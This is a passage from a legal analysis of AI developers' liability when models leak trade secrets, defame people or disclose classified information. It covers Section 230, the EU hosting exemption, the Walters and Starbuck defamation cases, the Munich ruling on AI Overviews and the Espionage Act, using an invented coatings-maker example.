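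Meta argued that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool produced several, with a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system" that the journalist had not written. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration but held that such language was "still the creation of Meta".

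On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, holding that Section 230 barred the claim. The plaintiffs there complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted scam ads, not that its AI had helped write them. The two rulings suggest that a company loses the defence if it adds its own words to other people's content, but not if it only spreads that content.

In June, Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' case under a federal statute that bars many securities fraud claims under state law. Goldman points out in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the plaintiffs' own theory led to the dismissal, because if Meta helped write false statements that sold shares, the suit was really about securities fraud. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits on that ground in July.

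Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes other limits of the March ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge took the allegations as true without making findings of fact. Katten lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter still call the ruling's conclusion that AI-generated content can be Meta's creation "unprecedented" within the Ninth Circuit. That conclusion is bad for a developer whose model composes an answer, because the engineer contributed less to the coating answer than the scammers did to the ads.

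*Bouck* also addresses whether a company knows what only its software has read. Meta said it did not know of the fraud because an automated system had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding" and said Meta could not plead ignorance on the ground that it had given the job to software. A trade secret owner could make the same argument against a developer whose filter had labelled a document confidential. Goldman and Tushnet both criticize this part of the decision, Goldman because the judge barely examined when a machine can be said to know anything. The criticism seems fair, particularly since the judge relied on how absurd the ads would look to a person.

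Other courts have ruled both ways on related technology. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California federal judge held that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were TikTok's own speech. A 2025 ruling is closer to the disclosure of secrets. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* reports that the court held that the data company LiveRamp was responsible for dossiers on people that it compiled for sale, though the underlying facts may all have come from others.

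AI companies have so far been reluctant to test in court whether Section 230 covers model outputs. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, reports that Character.AI did not plead Section 230 when a mother sued over her son's suicide. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, took this as a sign that the defence probably doesn't work for chatbots. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* gives a more tactical explanation: a company has little reason to risk a bad precedent when it can win on other grounds. Some defendants do win on other grounds, but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over its AI dismissed.

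A case about images may require a court to decide whether intermediary laws cover model outputs. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the suit to test Section 230. That summer, xAI was still trying to move a proposed class action over similar images to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

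An answer from an appeals court may take years. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can appeal. The delay would help the coatings maker, which could demand the developer's training records during that time and would have more leverage in settlement talks.

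### Text repeated word for word

The argument that the developer wrote the answer is weakest when the model repeats someone else's document exactly. Goldman reads *Bouck* as possibly denying protection to new material but not to text that a model copies from its index or from the user. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Nolan that immunity often survives when AI pulls out quotes or snippets as a search engine does. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a company can't say its chatbot only remixed other people's information if the false claim didn't exist before. The process sheet is different because it already existed and the coatings maker wrote all of it.

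The defence may be strongest when the leak is most exact, which is also when it harms the owner most. If the model recited half the sheet and made up the other temperatures, the developer might be immune for the real figures but responsible for the invented ones.

Developers may be reluctant to make this argument because they would have to say that their model passes on other people's documents, whereas OpenAI told the Munich court that ChatGPT stores no specific texts. A defendant in an American court can argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but copyright owners would certainly quote the statement against the developer.

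A more serious difficulty is that the coatings maker never gave the sheet to the developer, or to anyone else, for public display. *Batzel* is the main authority on whether that matters. A man named Smith emailed a museum security website, claiming that a lawyer, Ellen Batzel, owned looted art. The site's operator, Ton Cremers, sent the email to a mailing list and posted it online. Smith said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that information is "provided" only if a reasonable person in the service's position would conclude that its author had supplied it for publication online. It added that a magazine writer doesn't "provide" an article to a website merely by publishing it in print.

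This rule defeats the defence for two of the ways a model can acquire a secret. The engineering consultancy received the process sheet under a nondisclosure agreement, so it could hardly have thought that the coatings maker wanted it published. An employee who pastes source code into a chatbot is also sending something more like a private letter than a public post. If the provider trains on that chat and a later model repeats the code, *Batzel* is a strong precedent against immunity.

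A document crawled from the public web is a harder case. The developer would argue that anyone who uploads a file to a public repository appears to want people to read it, and that the test in *Batzel* depends on how things looked to the service, not what the contractor intended. It could add that courts protect search engines even though website owners don't send them their pages. The coatings maker would point to the word "confidential" on the sheet, but nobody at the developer read it. The court in *Batzel* didn't address whether its test protects a service that never looks at the material.

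*Batzel* also refers to the person who "created or developed" the information and furnished it to the service. The coatings maker created the sheet, but the contractor furnished it, at least indirectly. The developer would therefore have to argue that the contractor "developed" the sheet by exposing it.

*Accusearch* supports that reading of "developed". The company Accusearch sold people's confidential phone records through a website and argued that it had created nothing, because the records came from phone companies. The Tenth Circuit traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping and held that Accusearch had developed the records by exposing them to public view. But if a contractor develops a secret by uploading it to a repository, a model arguably develops it again by showing it to an engineer who would never have found that repository.

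The Tenth Circuit limited this by holding that a service is "responsible" only if it specifically encourages what is offensive about the content, just as someone who builds a highway isn't responsible for a bank robber who escapes on it. Accusearch had asked customers to request confidential records, paid researchers to get them and knew that the researchers used fraud or other illegal methods. The developer of a general-purpose model does none of this, so it would probably keep the defence under *Accusearch*, but a company that advertised its assistant as a way to see competitors' internal documents would not. The court's definition of "develop" also has critics. Goldman (2009), in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, quotes the concurring judge, who called the majority's reading of the statute "an unnecessary extension".

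The coatings maker probably has the better argument in the Ninth Circuit. Congress wanted to encourage people to post things online, and protecting a company that republishes a leaked document does little to further that goal. The developer's case would be stronger in a circuit that doesn't follow *Batzel*, or if its assistant had looked up the page and quoted it with a link, as a search engine does.

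*Batzel* helps the developer in one respect, because protection depends on what the service should have concluded when it received the information. If the developer reasonably took the February upload to be an ordinary publication, the letter that arrived the following June might not remove its protection. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that an immune service has little incentive to take down harmful material, even after someone complains.

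### The exceptions, and an odd gap for trade secrets

Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, so it is no defence to a prosecution for stealing trade secrets or violating the Espionage Act, which protects national defence information. The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* raised the maximum fine for an organisation that steals trade secrets to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. Trade secret theft requires intent, which a developer whose model leaks a secret by accident would not normally have.

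Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law. The exception does not cover civil claims under the DTSA, although lawyers usually count trade secrets as intellectual property. Section 2(g) of the DTSA provides that its civil provisions are not "a law pertaining to intellectual property for purposes of any other Act of Congress", and Section 230 is part of another Act.

A Massachusetts federal court applied this wording in 2018 in *Craft Beer Stellar, LLC v. Glassdoor, Inc*. A company that franchises craft beer shops had sued Glassdoor, a site where employees review employers, over anonymous posts that allegedly revealed its confidential information. Judge Saylor dismissed the federal trade secret claim under Section 230, calling the result "perhaps counterintuitive" but finding the text plain. Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?* found only one court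 that had addressed the wording.

It is less certain whether Section 230 bars claims under state trade secret law. Saylor left the question open because the state claim failed for another reason, which was that Glassdoor had no confidential relationship with the franchisor. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, so Section 230 can bar state claims. Goldman, in *New Paper*, explains section 2(g) as a way of preserving that position when Congress created a federal trade secret claim. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case about a newsreader's photograph in dating advertisements, and held that the exception also covers state intellectual property laws.

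The table shows what would follow for the coatings maker if a court decided that the sheet was someone else's information.

| Claim or charge | Ninth Circuit | Third Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret claim for disclosure | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| State trade secret claim for disclosure | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| Copyright claim over the sheet's wording | Allowed | Allowed |
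| Federal prosecution | Allowed | Allowed |

An owner worried about Section 230 should therefore plead state trade secret law as well as the DTSA, and consider suing in the Third Circuit. Many large American companies can be sued there because they are incorporated in Delaware. A copyright claim over the sheet's wording would avoid Section 230 entirely.

Section 230 often doesn't bar contract claims either. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue over a Yahoo employee's promise to remove fake profiles of her, because her claim relied on the promise and not on Yahoo's role as a publisher. The consultancy's promise of secrecy is at least as clear as the promise in that case.

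### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because a user may deliberately bypass a developer's safeguards, and thinks courts can consider that case by case. Miers would eventually like a new immunity designed for generative AI.

Later proposals go further. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. That December, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 after two years. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

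Excluding AI from Section 230 would not make developers automatically liable for leaks, because the coatings maker would still have to prove misappropriation.

### The hosting exemption in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives online services narrower protection. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for information "stored at the request of a recipient of the service" as long as it doesn't know the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access. Illegal content includes anything that breaks EU or national law, so the exemption can cover an unlawfully disclosed trade secret.

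A chatbot provider can probably rely on Article 6 for files that users upload and keep in their accounts. Its model's answers are different because the exemption covers services that store information "provided by" a user, and the engineer asked for the process sheet but didn't provide it. The provider may be storing the copy in the chat history at the engineer's request, but the disclosure happened when the answer first appeared on the screen.

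The argument about word-for-word repetition is also weaker here than under Section 230, because the text has to come from a recipient of the service. The developer's crawler collected the sheet, and nobody asked the developer to store it.

A host must also be reasonably passive. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the exemption for sellers' listings if it plays an active role, such as helping to optimise their presentation. A company whose model writes the text is more active than a marketplace that does this. A Munich court has treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content, according to Techdirt.

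The United Kingdom kept a similar hosting exemption, in regulations from 2002, after it left the EU. A developer that persuaded a court to apply the exemption in the EU or the UK would gain much less than it would in the United States. After receiving the coatings maker's letter, the developer would know about the disclosure and would lose the protection unless it acted quickly.

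## Who is liable when the output is defamatory?

An AI company that can't rely on Section 230 or the European hosting exemption has to defend a defamation claim on its merits. Courts have ruled on only a few such claims. OpenAI won one in Georgia in May 2025. In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers, and in July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google go ahead.

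### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and harmed the plaintiff's reputation. Lawyers call the communication "publication", although telling one other person is enough. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that a chatbot's answer to a single user may therefore count as publication, if the law treats the company and not the user as the speaker. An answer that only the defamed person saw doesn't count, which is a problem for people who discover a false answer by asking a chatbot about themselves.

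The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) has meant that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it doesn't require ill will. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must prove at least negligence in most cases.

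English law is stricter on whoever makes the statement, because an honest and careful mistake is generally no defence. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a story about the misbehaviour of an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages. A company whose model invents a crime and attaches a real name to it is in much the same position. However, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and an answer that one sceptical user reads will rarely cause it.

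### Repeating a libel and inventing one

Suppose the assistant in the invented example tells a buyer that the coatings maker faked its corrosion tests. The model may have memorized this accusation from a trade blog, or the accusation may be new.

If it came from the blog, anyone who repeats a libel is generally liable as if they had made it themselves, even if they add "according to a trade blog". Most American states protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, but that protection doesn't cover a garbled summary of a lawsuit. Distributors such as booksellers and libraries, however, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that they were passing on a libel. In *Vizetelly v Mudie's* (1900), an English lending library lost because it had overlooked the publisher's press notices recalling the book.

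A publisher must take care to get its facts right before printing, but a bookseller can't read every book in the shop, so it needn't investigate until something raises suspicion. The repetition rule seems to fit a developer better than the bookseller's standard does, even though a developer can fairly say that it can't read all its training data either. A bookseller's customer chooses a book and can see who wrote it, whereas the buyer asked about a company and got an accusation with no author, in words that the developer's model put together.

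The distributor rule fits an assistant that finds the blog post and quotes it with a link. It might also fit a model that recites the post word for word from its weights, although the comparison is weaker because the source is missing. In the United States, these are also the cases where Section 230 is most likely to bar the claim.

If the model made the accusation up, the company can't be repeating or distributing someone else's libel, so either the company published it or nobody did. Some cases are mixed, because a model can combine accurate sources into a false statement. Quinn Emanuel describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Bing's summary merged the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining them with the word "however". The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling.

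A user who passes on a false answer is also liable under the repetition rule, and may be easier to sue. As Quinn Emanuel points out, the chat records what the user asked, what the model answered and whether the user had reason to doubt the answer.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them correctly. When he supplied a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real suit was about alleged harassment by the attorney general.

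Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial.

Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's terms included a warning about errors. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl never published the accusation.

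Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce falsehoods. Judge Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reasoning that a developer could then not run a language model at all, "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason also classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, but he had failed to prove even negligence.

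Walters also lost on damages. He admitted under questioning that the answer had done him no harm, which rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The finding on harm seems plainly right. The finding on fault is reasonable given how little evidence Walters produced, but it shouldn't become a rule that matching industry practice is enough to show reasonable care. Goldman points out that OpenAI more or less sets its industry's standard. American courts have long refused to treat common practice as conclusive in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them. Cason's ruling on meaning depends so heavily on what Riehl knew that it offers little guidance about ordinary users. Goldman, who thinks Walters should never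 have sued, also sees only limited lessons in it.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Starbuck had complained to Google before he sued. His complaint in the suit lists 22 answers that Google's AI tools allegedly gave between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included false claims that women had accused Starbuck of rape, that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google didn't contend that any of them were true, but it asked the court to dismiss the suit for failing to allege publication, actual malice and damage.

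On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that point.

Google objected to the claim of publication because Starbuck had not identified anyone who read the 22 answers. Adams relied partly on two unnamed people who had approached Starbuck about false claims from Google's AI, and partly on the AI's own answer, when asked, that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck couldn't call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its answer. Adams responded that it was at least possible that this answer was true.

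The number is probably worthless as evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations and can make up a precise user count as easily as a criminal conviction. Adams could still accept the number because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether success is "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than federal courts use. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

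On damage, Google argued that Tennessee law, which doesn't presume harm, should apply. Adams found that the choice of law made no difference, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck had described his fear of being attacked over the false accusations.

The case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses. Starbuck will have to find people who read the chatbot's statements about him. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying the two people who approached him would probably be a problem. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its chatbot. Quinn Emanuel reports that they settled in August 2025, and that Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias.

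Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a better case that it was harmed. It alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, falsely told users that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and claims $110 million to $210 million in damages. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court.

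### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The German case also concerned AI Overviews. When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche*, or "scam". In January 2026 the suggested search produced an overview that began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and had links to other companies, which were in fact unrelated to it. One source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

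The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, in case 26 O 869/26, LG München I (2026) prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only showing other people's information, and that German law requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it summarized and evaluated its sources in its own words and under its own headings, ended with advice for customers, and contained claims that appeared in none of the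 linked pages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

The judges also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented claim that took some work to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners hadn't made the false statements.

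The warning letter mattered less than it would in an American court, because German law allows an injunction against a party that directly causes the harm, whether or not it was at fault. The court considered whether a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. Google was showing a different text by the time of the hearing, but the court granted the injunction anyway because Google had not given a binding promise and its system might produce the old text again.

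The judges also considered whether the statements were true. They held that Google had to support claims this damaging, and that the bad customer reviews it pointed to didn't prove the accusations because they were anonymous. They refused to prohibit a statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collection partner, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a person's, since an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction.

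This is a first-instance ruling on an interim injunction. It awarded no damages, and fault would normally matter to a damages claim. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares it with another German decision that took a different approach, and finds that under both, a provider is in principle liable as the author of an AI output if users understand the output as the provider's own statement.

### Whose state of mind counts?

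Nobody at the developer reads an answer before the user does, so it's hard to say who could have acted with actual malice. Quinn Emanuel calls it implausible that a model "knew" its next word was false. Adams applied the usual rule for organisations, which is that the plaintiff must eventually prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. That rule goes back to *Sullivan*, in which the *New York Times* had printed an advertisement that articles in its own files contradicted. The staff responsible had not checked the files, and the Supreme Court held that the files alone did not show that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't know that an answer is false merely because the truth is somewhere in its training data.

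One of Starbuck's theories avoids this difficulty by claiming that Google designed the falsehoods. He alleges that the AI generated text admitting a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams let the theory stand until discovery, but a model's output is not reliable evidence of its makers' motives, and a user can easily prompt it to produce a confession. Internal emails or training instructions would be much better evidence of those motives.

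It's harder to say when a known error rate amounts to recklessness. Every newspaper knows that it will print some false statements this year, but that doesn't make each article reckless. Suppose a model answers ten million questions a day about people and falsely accuses someone in one answer out of 10,000. The developer can be sure that the model will make about 1,000 false accusations a day, but any particular answer is 99.99% likely not to contain one. American courts ask whether the defendant seriously doubted the particular statement, and an average error rate doesn't show that the developer did.

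An error rate for a specific kind of output might help show recklessness. If the developer's own tests show that half of the model's unsourced accusations of crime are false, the developer knows that the next one is as likely to be false as true, and leaving the model unchanged would look much more like recklessness. *Walters* doesn't rule out this argument. According to Adams, the Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer "would probably be false", and tests of this kind could supply that evidence. They would be even stronger evidence for a private plaintiff, who needs to prove only negligence, particularly if the developer could have blocked unsourced accusations cheaply.

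### After a complaint

Courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a newspaper's later refusal to correct an article doesn't prove that it knew of the error when it published. A chatbot is different because it writes a new answer for each user. If a developer learns from a complaint on Monday that its model falsely calls someone a rapist, and the model repeats this to another user on Friday, Friday's answer is a new publication made after the developer knew of the error.

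Starbuck is trying to show this. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and again in February 2024. He also corresponded with a Google employee, who wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Google said his legal complaint should have described the letters' contents and that a legal department isn't responsible for what the AI writes. Adams thought the people responsible might well include the legal department, since running such a product is a team effort.

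A developer that ignores a specific, credible complaint is probably liable for later repetitions of the same falsehood. The complaint doesn't make it liable for everything the model might say about that person. A developer told about an invented assault doesn't thereby know about an invented shooting, although after a dozen invented crimes it would have good reason to doubt the next one. The complaint has to be credible because people also object to true statements. A developer that investigates and reasonably concludes that the statement is true isn't reckless, even if that conclusion is wrong. If an English court treated the developer as the author, the developer could be liable even for the first answer.

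### Does a warning protect the company?

AI companies commonly warn users that answers may be wrong. Walters argued that such warnings shouldn't be enough to avoid liability. In a brief that Law360 quotes in *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story with "I don't know if this is true or not". The comparison is good because expressing doubt before making an accusation doesn't by itself prevent liability for libel. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court said that adding "in my opinion" doesn't stop a statement from implying a false fact.

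Besides a general warning, Riehl had a specific reason to distrust ChatGPT's summary, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document. A notice that the service "can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones are false. AEI, a think tank, sees the *Walters* outcome as beneficial because it encourages companies to disclose their products' faults. That benefit would be greater if courts gave most weight to specific warnings and little to standard ones.

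Google also argued in Munich that users know they must check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a reader's ability to discover a falsehood doesn't excuse whoever stated it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The overview made complete sense by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link, a point that companies marketing their models as research assistants will find hard to rebut.

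The defence is weakest when the reader never saw a warning. Suppose the buyer copies the claim about faked corrosion tests into an email to a colleague, who sees a confident accusation and no warning. Under American law, the original publisher can be responsible for repetition it should have expected, and developers know that people copy answers into emails and reports. A software firm that builds its assistant on the developer's model may also leave the warning out. The terms of use don't help the developer here, since neither the colleague nor the coatings maker agreed to them.

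In Delaware, Adams declined to consider Google's warnings at this stage because the record did not show who had seen which one. She also did not accept Google's argument that Starbuck must show his readers believed the accusations. Under Delaware law, the test is how a third party would understand the statement, not whether the actual reader believed it. A court that follows this approach could find an answer defamatory even if a reader like Riehl did not believe it, though the reader's disbelief would still reduce the damages.

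### Why the same warning doesn't help with a secret

If the coatings maker did fake its tests, it has no defamation claim, however much business it loses. But truth doesn't protect the developer when the model discloses the process sheet. A notice that the oven temperatures might be wrong doesn't make them secret again, and the rival's engineer can check them by curing a trial batch.

A warning might partly support the engineer's excuse that the sheet looked fictional, but it doesn't help a developer that keeps supplying the figures after receiving the coatings maker's letter. By suing over a leaked secret, the coatings maker would confirm that the figures are correct, whereas a company that sues over a libel publicly denies the statement. The coatings maker will therefore want the court to keep the figures out of the public record.

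## What if the information is classified?

A government can prosecute people who disclose its secrets, and in the United States Section 230 is no defence to a federal prosecution. But most secrecy offences depend on what the defendant knew or had reason to believe, so a developer that unknowingly trained on a leaked document has probably committed no crime. Its legal position gets worse once an official tells it that its model contains classified information.

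Suppose the coatings maker in the invented example had developed its coating for US Navy ships, and the Navy had classified the process sheet as "Secret". Everything else happens as before.

### How classified text reaches a model

Leaked documents stay on the public web for years. WikiLeaks published about 250,000 American diplomatic cables in 2010 and 2011, and news sites still host many of the files that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency. Crawlers that gather training data collect these pages like any others. Developers rarely say exactly what they trained on, so outsiders usually can't tell which leaks a model has seen. The most famous leaks are the most widely copied, which makes a model more likely to memorize them.

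Officials can also put secrets into a chatbot themselves, which security staff call a spill. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive but unclassified contracting documents, marked "for official use only", to the public version of ChatGPT. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude at home and gets as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official did not describe taking classified work home, but a gap that large creates a strong temptation to do so.

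AI companies also have agreements to supply models for the government's classified systems, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). Vincent reports that the Pentagon runs commercial models both on these systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, with different suppliers and security levels for each. A model given a classified file only in its context does not store the file in its weights.

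Training on such files would change that. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. The companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* notes that the trained models would be separate military versions. A secret they memorized should therefore not turn up in the public ChatGPT.

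A daily.dev summary of the same report describes a harder problem, leakage between military users with different clearances. A model might, for instance, tell an unauthorized officer an operative's identity. The consultancy that fine-tuned a model on its clients' files had the same problem. The simplest solution is to restrict access to people who are allowed to see everything in the training data, but that would exclude many of the people the model is meant to help.

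AI may also release secrets by labelling them wrongly. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a planned trial of software that would help decide what to classify. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the software could reduce human errors but might also make its own errors faster. If the software wrongly cleared a document for release, a developer that later crawled it would see no classification marking and have no reason to suspect it was secret.

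### The American offences

*Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a survey of the law for Congress, explains that no single American statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. The table shows the three provisions that matter most to a developer. Sections 793(e) and 798 belong to the Espionage Act, which dates from 1917. Section 2274 is part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and covers "Restricted Data", which is roughly any information about nuclear weapons, or about making and using nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it.

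| Provision | Information covered | Prohibited act | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | Documents or information about national defence that the defendant has no authority to hold | Passing it to someone not entitled to it, or keeping it and failing to hand it to the proper official | Wilfulness; for "information", also reason to believe it could harm the US or help a foreign nation |
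| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Passing it to an unauthorized person, publishing it, or using it against US interests | Knowledge and wilfulness |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data, whether the defendant holds it lawfully or not | Passing it to anyone | Intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be used that way |

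Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, or life under section 2274 if the defendant had the harmful intent.

Section 793(e) fits the Navy's process sheet best. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the Navy had classified it. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly to include military preparedness generally. According to Mulligan and Elsea, the government must show that disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government, and the jury decides whether the information relates to national defense. Section 798 wouldn't apply, because an anti-corrosion coating has nothing to do with codes or interception.

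What a model's weights contain could also matter under section 793(e) of the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Its "reason to believe" requirement applies to "information" but not to a "document", "writing" or "instrument". If a court accepted the Munich view that a model contains the texts it has memorized, a prosecutor could argue that the weights are a document and that the requirement does not apply. This argument seems strained when the disclosure is an answer on a screen, and the prosecutor would still have to prove wilfulness.

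In criminal law, acting wilfully generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A developer can't wilfully disclose a sheet if none of its staff know it has the sheet. Until someone points the sheet out, the developer is therefore very unlikely to be guilty under either Espionage Act provision.

Classified documents are easier to spot than trade secrets. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), usually called Executive Order 13526, required agencies to mark each document with its level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) in an "immediately apparent" way. A developer could easily search its training data for these markings. If its staff recognised a file from that search as a current secret and the developer trained on it anyway, it would have difficulty denying that it knew the file was classified. A marking proves little by itself, because declassified records, novels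 and training manuals contain the same words.

Section 2274, *Communication of Restricted Data*, does not use the word "willfully", but it sets a stricter standard than section 793(e) for what a developer must have had reason to believe. Under section 2274, the developer must have had reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, whereas under section 793(e) it is enough to have reason to believe that the information "could be" used that way. Any company with millions of users has reason to believe that a nuclear secret *could* help a foreign nation. Proving that it had reason to believe this *will* happen is much harder, unless, for example, its security team had caught a foreign agency extracting the data and the company had left the model running.

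### After an official complains

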